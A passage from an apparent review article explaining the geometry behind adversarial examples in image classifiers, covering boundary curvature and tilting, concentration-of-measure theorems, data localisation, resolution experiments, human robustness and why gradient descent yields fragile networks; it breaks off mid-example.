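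The other possible explanation is curvature. Suppose the boundary bends towards the image with radius R in every direction. After noise moves the image sideways by 10D, the boundary is closer by about 50D²/R. If R is 130D, this removes 38% of the distance, which affects the flip rate as much as using an attack perturbation 1.6 times as long as necessary. Such a gentle bend would be hard to detect near the image.

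The semi-random experiment helps to choose between these explanations. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is about ten times as long as the worst case, so it moves the image as far sideways as Sutton and colleagues' noise does. If the boundary bent towards the images strongly enough to cause the extra flips, these perturbations would have been clearly shorter than the flat model predicts, but on CIFAR-10 they were 10% longer. Fawzi and colleagues used a different network, trained on all ten classes, and their search could also have missed shorter perturbations in the subspace. But they measured distances with an iterative search, which is more accurate, and the flat model fits those distances well. The main cause is therefore more likely to be an overstated distance. Repeating the noise test on the same networks with a stronger attack would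 settle the question.

### Where the boundary is curved

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the decision boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and significantly curved in very few. The curvature in those few directions tends to be negative (in the paper's sign convention), so bends towards the image and away from it do not fully cancel. If only one direction in a hundred is curved, those directions must bend a hundred times as sharply to have the same average effect on noise as a boundary that curves equally in every direction.

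The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes the same pattern in the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The loss has almost no curvature in most directions around an image and a lot in a few. The review attributes noise robustness to the flat directions, where the network acts like a linear classifier, and vulnerability to the curved ones. Its explanation of noise robustness fits the square-root law. Its explanation of vulnerability adds curvature, which the law does not require, since a linear classifier has none and is still easy to attack.

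A direction may also be flat simply because changes along it have little effect on the network's output. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), moving images along flat directions left the class scores nearly unchanged over a wide range of distances, whereas moving them along curved directions could bring them into a chosen class. The paper concludes that networks use the curved directions to recognise ordinary images and make little use of the rest. If so, noise is harmless because most of it lies along directions that barely affect the output. The same is true of the linear classifier, where d − 1 of the d directions have no effect on the output.

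The flat model clearly fails in at least one case, that of universal perturbations, each of which makes a network misclassify most images it is added to. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that real networks are fooled by much smaller universal perturbations than a locally flat decision boundary predicts, and that the difference arises because the boundary curves in similar directions near different images.

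*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also reports a positive correlation between boundary curvature and adversarial vulnerability, and finds that boundaries pass close to natural images within large subspaces, across architectures and datasets. It adds to the evidence that adversarial training makes boundaries more linear. If so, excessive linearity cannot be the whole reason why ordinary networks are vulnerable. A flat boundary guarantees a large gap between the sizes of random and adversarial perturbations needed to cross it, but flatness doesn't determine how far the boundary is from the images.

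### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) agreed with Goodfellow and colleagues that random noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary in high dimensions. But they disputed the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to bring the boundary close to the input.

They first objected that the score can grow with d, just as the attack's effect on it does. If an image gains pixels of the same kind, with weights of the same kind, then w·x grows in proportion to d, and the attack's effect remains the same fraction of it. They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. For 99% of the test digits to be misclassified, the attack needed an L2 norm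 of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the digits noticeably easier to attack.

The experiment is sound, but it does not remove the gap between noise and attack. Enlarging the digits raises the input dimension, which makes the classifier more robust to noise but not to attack. Noise now needs about seven times as much change per pixel, while the attack needs the same as before. The advantage of the gradient direction over a random one therefore rises from a factor of 28 to a factor of 200.

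The objection also requires the weights to line up with the image, as they do for enlarged digits. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products in w·x mostly cancel and the score grows only like √d, so the change caused by the attack outgrows it. Some theories of untrained networks, whose weights are random, start from this case.

Tanay and Griffin next objected by constructing two classes of images with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach its boundary, and a person could not tell which class that image belongs to either.

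This refutes the claim that every high-dimensional linear classifier has adversarial examples. The square-root law still holds for this classifier. The shortest attack has an L2 norm of about 35, and noise would have to be about 100 times as long to flip the answer often. A large gap between the two lengths therefore does not prove that a classifier is defective. The gap becomes a problem when D is so small that a person would not notice the change.

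They also questioned whether adversarial examples for linear classifiers resemble those for deep networks. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had judged the pattern not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, are invisible fine-grained patterns with no obvious meaning. The linear argument alone does not predict this difference in visibility.

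### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Suppose, for example, that one class has x₁ = 1, the other has x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always 0. The score x₁ separates them perfectly, with a boundary at distance 1 from every point. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same answers on all of the data, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from every point. The shortest attack on this second score mainly changes x₂, which is unrelated to the class.

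Real data seldom have a direction with no variation, but a direction with little variation works almost as well. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of points. If the variance were exactly zero, the same tilt would change no classifications and would bring the boundary about six times closer to the data. The tilt therefore barely affects test accuracy. Noise of a given length does more harm because the boundary is nearer, but the attack keeps its √d advantage over noise.

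Boundary tilting complements the linear derivation, because tilting can explain a small D and the dimension then explains why noise seldom reaches the boundary. The mathematics of tilting covers only linear classifiers, so applying it to deep networks is an analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends this analogy by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the natural images.

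Tanay and Griffin showed that the boundary's tilt can be a form of overfitting. When they trained support vector machines with too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights), the boundary tilted to fit accidents of the training data. Enough regularisation avoided the strongest adversarial examples. They also recognised that removing tilt could reduce accuracy, because a low-variance direction may carry real information about the class.

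Goodfellow and colleagues had already doubted that overfitting was a general explanation, because networks trained on different data often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. This agreement is also consistent with tilt towards low-variance directions that help to predict the class, since different networks could learn to use the same directions.

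## How can a classifier be accurate and still have an error close to almost every input?

When inputs have thousands of dimensions, an error set that has very little probability can still lie close to nearly all of them, and for some kinds of data it has to. In two or three dimensions, such a set is usually far from most inputs.

### Two overlapping balls

Sutton and colleagues prove that this is possible in a simple model. Two classes of data each fill a ball of radius 1. The centres lie on the first axis, at −ε and +ε. The classifier answers according to the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, so its boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. With ε = 0.05, the classes overlap almost entirely in low dimensions. In two dimensions, they are discs that share 94% of their area, and the classifier is right only 53% of the time.

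In 10,000 dimensions, the same classifier labels almost every input correctly, but a small perturbation can make it misclassify almost any of them. The table gives the bounds for data spread evenly over each ball, with perturbations of length δ = 0.1.

| Quantity | Upper bound | Value for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong | ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2) | about 2 in a million |
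| Share of inputs that no perturbation of length δ can flip | ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) | about 2 in a million |
| Chance that an input is misclassified after a random perturbation of length up to δ | (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2) | about 3 in 100,000 |

All three results hold because points in a high-dimensional ball vary little in any single direction. Each ball has a radius of 1, but the x₁ of a random point in it typically differs from the centre's by only 1/√n, or 0.01. The boundary is 0.05 from each centre, which is five standard deviations, so errors are rare. An attack that shifts points by 0.1 along the first axis, or ten standard deviations, moves nearly all of them across the boundary. By the square-root law, random noise of the same length typically changes x₁ by only 0.001, a tenth of a standard deviation.

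The bounds are loose. Here x₁ approximately follows a normal distribution, so the error rate is about 3 in 10 million with or without the noise. Even noise 25 times as long as the attack would cause errors on only about 3% of inputs.

The attack is also easy to find and reuse. The input gradient of any increasing loss points exactly along the first axis, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. A perturbation that pushes one point more than 0.1 past the boundary also fools another random point of the same class with probability above 99.999%.

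In this model, however, shifting the ball of class 0 by 0.1 along the first axis turns it into the ball of class 1, so the attacked point is a typical member of the other class. The classifier has therefore usually made no mistake under the error-region definition of Diochnos and colleagues. The model shows how noise can fail to cross a boundary that lies close to every point, but it doesn't explain why a network errs on an image whose true label hasn't changed.

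The bounds also depend on how evenly the data fill the balls. If the density anywhere reaches A times the uniform density, all three bounds grow by a factor of A, and an exponentially large A makes them useless.

### Concentration of measure and the concentric spheres

The two-ball model has one particular classifier, but other theorems apply to every classifier. They use a property of high-dimensional distributions called concentration of measure, which means that almost all the probability lies close to any set that is not tiny. The standard example is the surface of a sphere. If a set covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, all but about one in 7 million points on the sphere lie within 0.1 of that set, even though two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. This holds whether the set is a hemisphere or thousands of scattered patches, because of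 all the sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere leaves the most points far away. This result is the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, and it has a counterpart for Gaussian noise.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a task with unambiguous labels. The two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, so a perfect classifier only has to measure an input's distance from the centre. They searched for errors by running PGD and projecting each step back onto the original input's sphere, so that the true label could not change.

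In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet the search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

Their theorem links the error rate to this distance. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

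Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p of a normal distribution below it. The proof asks how someone could arrange a given amount of error to keep it as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement is a single cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a cap that holds 1% of the surface must begin only 2.33/√n above the equator, and nearly all the points lie close to the equator.

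For n = 500 and an accuracy of 99%, the nearest error is at most about 0.10 away on average. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below 2 in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. On this task, the networks' errors could therefore be much further away only if there were fewer of them.

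The theorem does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero, so perfect robustness is still possible on the spheres. A simpler network, which squares its hidden values, reached a perfect solution with the full training data. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network makes no errors if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When it was trained on only a million points, 325 of the 500 α's were outside this range, but its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

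This network can be accurate even though some of its α's are wrong. A random point's squared length is spread fairly evenly across the 500 coordinates, so the classifier's answer depends on the average of the α's, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards the axes whose α's are wrong in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could again find errors.

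They then tested whether real images follow a similar law and found that MNIST does not. They constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off the digits at one end of the direction in which MNIST varies most. This set contains 1% of the digits, and its average L2 distance from a digit is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. No theorem based on the error rate alone can therefore explain why the network's errors are so close, since a set with slightly more errors could be five times as far away. Adversarial training also supports this conclusion, because it had made MNIST networks more robust without reducing their test error.

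### Data spread over a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that needs no errors to begin with. Images with d pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a d-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to data spread evenly over it, and suppose that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to that class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

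1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published statement has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out the misprint and derive the version above from the original proof.)

The argument takes three steps:

1. The part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes fills at least half of it.
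2. By concentration of measure, almost all of the cube lies within ε of that part. The remaining safe region has a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
3. The class can place at most U times that much probability in the safe region.

If the data fill the cube evenly, U = 1, and more than 99% of images have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. For CIFAR-10, only about 7 images in a million would have no adversarial example within a distance of 1.74, which is the L2 norm of a full step at the usual limit of 8/255. By comparison, two random points in that cube are typically about 22.6 apart. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an attack that respects the 8/255 limit on each pixel, and Shafahi and colleagues note that their bound is weak for the L-infinity norm.

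The theorem holds for every classifier, including one that is always right. When that classifier changes its answer, the true label has changed too. The theorem therefore implies that, for evenly spread data, no rule for labelling images, including the one people use, could be stable under small changes. But people's labels are mostly stable under changes of this size, so real image classes can't be spread so evenly.

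### Are image classes too localised for these theorems?

The bound for the cube weakens very quickly when the data do not fill the cube. Suppose a class is spread evenly, but each of the 3,072 pixel values uses only 99% of its range. The class then occupies 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is about 2.6 × 10¹³, and the bound gives no guarantee for distances below about 3. If each value uses half of its range, the bound gives no guarantee below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

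Real images are far more restricted than that, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues recognised that a class confined to a low-dimensional surface has infinite density, so the bound guarantees nothing. They suggested thickening the surface by adding a little noise to every pixel, then applying the theorem to the result. But a thin layer still has an enormous density. If a class varied in only a few dozen directions and the noise were limited to 8/255, the theorem would guarantee errors only at distances of about 52 or more, close to the cube's full diagonal of 55.

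Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalised this objection as a theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. (Pal and colleagues call this "concentrated", but "localised", the term used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, avoids confusion with concentration of measure.) Pal and colleagues prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised, and that all classes must be localised if they are equally common.

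The proof relies on high-dimensional shapes losing volume quickly as they shrink. Suppose a classifier assigns a ball of radius 1 to a class. Only points in the inner ball of radius 0.9 are safe from every perturbation of length 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, the inner ball has 0.9³⁰⁷² of the original volume, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹. If the classifier is robust, nearly all of the class's inputs must lie in that tiny fraction of its region.

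Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes' sets to stay apart even after each is expanded by twice the perturbation size. A classifier that gives every point close to a class's set the label of that class is then robust. They also construct data on a sphere that satisfy this condition, with one class packed tightly around a pole and the other spread over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary near the pole separates the classes robustly, because almost all of the spread-out class lies near the equator. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the theory to attacks that change only a few pixels, and finds that localisation again determines whether a robust classifier exists.

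This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the data are spread out, but it means that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples inevitable. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding one, and other researchers have shown that finding one is computationally hard for some problems.

### What happens when only the resolution changes?

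Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness per pixel is the same at every size. If no classifier can withstand a perturbation of length ε on the small digits, none can withstand one of length 2ε on digits twice as wide. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for 56 × 56 digits, although the images have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

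Copying pixels adds no detail, so it is a limited test. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported a more realistic one. They shrank large photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures made by ten image generators, each to several resolutions. The networks had to recognise the seed, the dish or the generator.

They measured localisation by drawing the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. They report the box's volume as λ, where the volume is exp(−λn) for n input values. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05 of the full brightness range. Part of this change reflects the smoothness of all photographs, since the box around the whole dataset also shrank, but the boxes around single classes shrank faster.

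These volumes are rough estimates. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and compressing the originals. But a few hundred seed photographs cannot show all the ways a seed might look. The conclusion does not depend on precise values, though. Even with λ = 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues would give no guarantee until the root-mean-square change per pixel value reached about half the brightness range.

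Attacks became easier as resolution increased, although higher resolution might be expected to help if localisation were all that mattered. The researchers attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions and four kinds of training or defence on each of the three datasets. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this threshold for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on pictures of food and more than 20 on generated pictures.

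The mean squared change does not account for larger images having more values to change. The table gives the thresholds for two of the food networks as a root-mean-square change, in steps of the 256-level brightness scale, and as an L2 norm.

| Resolution | Ordinary MobileNet: steps per value | L2 norm | Adversarially trained ResNet-50: steps per value | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
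| 128 × 128 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

As the number of input values grew 39-fold, the L2 norm of the attack hardly changed for the ordinary network and more than doubled for the adversarially trained one. Higher resolution therefore allowed attacks to succeed with a smaller change per pixel, but did not make them easier at a fixed L2 norm. The finding still matters because the change per pixel is probably the better guide to what a person would notice.

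Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks. A simple argument suggests that it comes from the networks. A classifier could shrink each large picture to 64 × 64 by averaging blocks of pixels, then pass the result to a robust network for small pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would withstand about the same change per pixel as the small-picture network. Its clean accuracy would be lower than a good high-resolution network's, but its robustness would not fall as the pictures grew. The networks in the experiment evidently did not learn anything equivalent.

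The adversarial training may also have been weaker on larger pictures. It used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had that L2 length, as is usual in L2 attacks, the networks never trained on perturbations longer than 2. A perturbation of that length makes about a sixth as much change per pixel at 400 × 400 as at 64 × 64. This could explain part of the decline in the adversarially trained networks, but not the decline in the ordinary ones.

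### How much of image space does a network assign to each class?

The theorem of Pal and colleagues suggests that a robust network might give a class's label only to inputs near real members of the class. Salvatore and colleagues found in March 2026 that ordinary networks do almost the opposite. They studied a class's "perceptual manifold", their term for the set of all inputs that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 90%. To sample it, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 90%.

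They then estimated how many dimensions the samples span, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Here the λ's are the variances of the samples along their D principal axes. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and D if they vary equally in every direction.

For a WideResNet with no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class scored about 10 on the same measure and about 20 on another measure based on the distances between neighbouring samples. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave similar results, and a prompt of random letters produced as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".

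Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it stayed high over much of the range. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 depending on the class. In one with 71% robust accuracy, it was only 80 for deer, and a sample from that class looked recognisably like a deer. Averaged over all classes, though, even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, many times that of natural images.

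Salvatore and colleagues propose that these high dimensions are the origin of adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it. They support the idea with a toy model, in which an ellipsoid with d dimensions sits at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

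(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, they find that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

The toy model shows that dimension can control distance when the set is an ellipsoid of a given size and random position, but a network's set may not be like that. Even within the model, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of a full attack at the CIFAR-10 limit. A high dimension also does not always make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin's classifier separates images with a black right half from images with a white one. It assigns half of the input space to each class however many dimensions there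 are, but an attacker has to turn the right half grey to fool it.

The correlation across networks is also difficult to interpret, because the sampling method ties the dimension to fragility. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to the starting noise makes it 90% confident. The samples are then still almost pure noise, which varies nearly equally in all 3,072 dimensions. Measuring the starting images alone would give a ratio near 3,060. If a network is robust, the noise must change more, which gives the samples more opportunity to become alike. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if dimension had no causal role. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements from natural images and obtained slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with the originals, but this does not check the dimensions.

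Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without the first causing the second. A better test of the causal claim would be to reduce the dimension by some other method and then measure robust accuracy. The experiments do show that ordinary networks confidently assign vast numbers of noise images to each class, and that the most robust networks still assign far more than people would.

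### Human vision as evidence that robustness is possible

Pal and colleagues cite human vision as an example of a classifier with good, though imperfect, robustness. If people can recognise images accurately after any small change, then a robust classifier exists and image classes must be localised. The strength of this argument depends on how robust people really are.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) compared people with networks on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network scored 74% under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. In a small study, they showed people perturbed images that had fooled this network and estimated that human accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. They attribute most of the human errors to perturbations that had changed what the picture showed, so the original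 label no longer fitted.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same problem with a different robust model. Some perturbations within 8/255 led both the model and people to classify a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. A perfect score at this limit may therefore be the wrong target. But ordinary networks score zero there, so ambiguous images can explain only a small part of their failure.

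The 90% figure probably overstates how robust people are, because the attacker optimised the perturbations against a network, and perturbations made for one classifier are usually weaker against another. Nobody can compute the input gradient of a human visual system, so people have never faced the equivalent of a direct PGD attack.

Even these borrowed attacks have some effect on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw images only briefly made more errors when the images carried perturbations designed to fool networks. Most were also less accurate than when they saw the same perturbations flipped vertically. Flipping a perturbation preserves its statistics apart from orientation, so the extra errors came from how the perturbation matched the particular image and not simply from degraded quality. Bartoldson and colleagues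 also cite experiments in which perturbations made against robust networks fooled people who had plenty of time, and others in which researchers attacked the responses of primate neurons.

These effects are much weaker than those on an ordinary network. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that humans would have an equivalent failure only if a tiny change to any picture, such as one of bananas, could make people see any class the attacker chose, such as a crocodile. Difficult photographs, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions do not meet this standard.

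Networks made somewhat robust by adversarial training also seem to categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The classifiers predicted individual choices about as well as chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images built to make pairs of other models disagree, the four classifiers did better than chance but worse than the human majority.

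Human vision is good evidence that the geometry of natural images permits much more robustness than ordinary networks have, at least against the attacks tested on people. It is weaker evidence that a network could learn that robustness from labelled photographs alone, because training can produce a fragile classifier even when a robust one exists that fits the same data equally well.

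## Why does ordinary training tend to produce networks that are easy to fool?

A network is easy to fool even before training, because random weights put its decision boundary close to almost every input. Training can fit the data without removing this weakness, and it can add another. In several simplified settings, researchers have proved that gradient descent ends at a fragile classifier even though a robust one fits the same data.

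### Fragility before training

Training starts from random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step on the input almost always changes the answer of a network in this state. The network has a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies the d input values by random weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then adds some of the neurons' outputs, subtracts the others, and answers according to the sign of the result.

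Suppose an input has d values with a typical size of 1, so its length is √d. Designers scale the initial weights so that signals neither explode nor die out as they pass through the network, which gives the output a typical size of about 1, however large d is. The input gradient also has a length of about 1, and it hardly changes when the input moves a distance much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. Apart from a constant factor, that step is 1/√d of the input's length, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph.

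Random networks are easy to fool for the same reason as a linear classifier whose weights are unrelated to the image, because the score is small compared with the change that a well-chosen perturbation can cause. "Fooling" a random network only means changing its answer, since it has no accuracy to lose. Bubeck and colleagues showed that random networks are close enough to linear for this argument to apply to them. For random ReLU networks, the attacker does not need to know the input, because one fixed direction works for almost all inputs.

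Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, although the constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that some extremely deep random networks give almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot change the output much. Their paper and the one it extends both limit how wide the layers can be. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed that limit by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction.

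Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof uses concentration of measure and gives no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step, again about 1/√d of the input's length, finds one with at least 95% probability.

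Neither convolutional theorem fits ordinary photographs well. The distance in Daniely's bound depends on the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three, which makes that distance longer than the image itself. Daniely and Mehalel assume that the number of values per position does not grow much from one layer to the next, but the first layer of a typical image network increases it from 3 to 64.

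### Gradient size and image resolution

An input's L2 norm divided by √d is its root-mean-square pixel value, which is at most 1 for ordinary images and hardly changes when a picture is enlarged. The random-network theorems therefore suggest that the L2 norm of a successful attack should stay about the same as resolution rises, while the change per pixel falls in proportion to 1/√d.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached the same conclusion for attacks with an L-infinity limit. They proved that, for most common network designs at initialisation, the effect of such an attack on the loss grows like the square root of the input dimension. Their experiments found that this growth persists after training.

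The resolution experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fit this pattern. For their ordinary MobileNet, the L2 norm of the attack hardly changed between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, while the change per pixel value fell by a factor of 5.3, compared with the 6.25 predicted by the random-network scaling. The trained network became easier to fool as resolution rose, much as an untrained one would. Training could produce the same scaling in another way, so this does not prove that the initial weights were the cause.

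### Directions that the data never constrain

Training can leave part of a network's random initialisation unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer, each training example changes a hidden neuron's input weights by a multiple of that example's input, so the total change is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it never change. More generally, the weights keep their initial component along any direction in input space in which the training data have no component.

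Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences. Let p be the share of hidden neurons that are active at an input, meaning that their totals are not negative, and let q be the share of directions that the data leave unused. After training, the part of the input gradient that lies in the unused directions almost always has a length of at least

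√(pq/2).

If half the neurons are active and the data use only a tenth of the directions, this is 0.47. The whole gradient had a length of about 0.71 before training, so most of it remains.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small perturbation in the unused directions can change the network's answer, and that the same perturbation works for many inputs. It moves an input further from the data of both classes, so there is no reason for the true label to change. Boundary tilting can therefore arise simply from the network's initial weights. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the score x₁ + 10x₂ was fragile because x₂ was 0 in all of the data. Gradient descent on such data would leave the weight on x₂ at its initial value.

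Real images nearly meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. The data vary only a little in the remaining directions, so training does adjust the weights there, but slowly.

In this model, two simple changes make the network harder to fool. Smaller initial weights mean smaller leftover weights, and an L2 penalty shrinks any part of the weights that the data do not constrain. But image networks routinely train with such a penalty and remain easy to fool, so leftover weights can be only part of the explanation. The theorem about actual perturbations also covers only very narrow networks, with at most eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, although the bound on the gradient holds for any width.

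### Small weights and distant boundaries

Gradient descent can also make a network fragile in directions in which the data do vary. This comes from its implicit bias, which is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

With the usual logistic loss, training continues after the network has classified every example correctly, because larger weights reduce the loss further. In the ReLU networks studied here, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any answers, so only their relative sizes matter. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that with tiny steps and unlimited time these relative sizes approach those of a solution to

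minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where f is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. (Strictly, they approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, which may not be the best one.) In other words, training looks for the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. In a network with a hidden layer, they can bring it closer.

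In one example, each input has 10,000 values and the data form 100 clusters, 50 in each class. The cluster centres are each 100 from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest centre tolerates perturbations of up to about 70.

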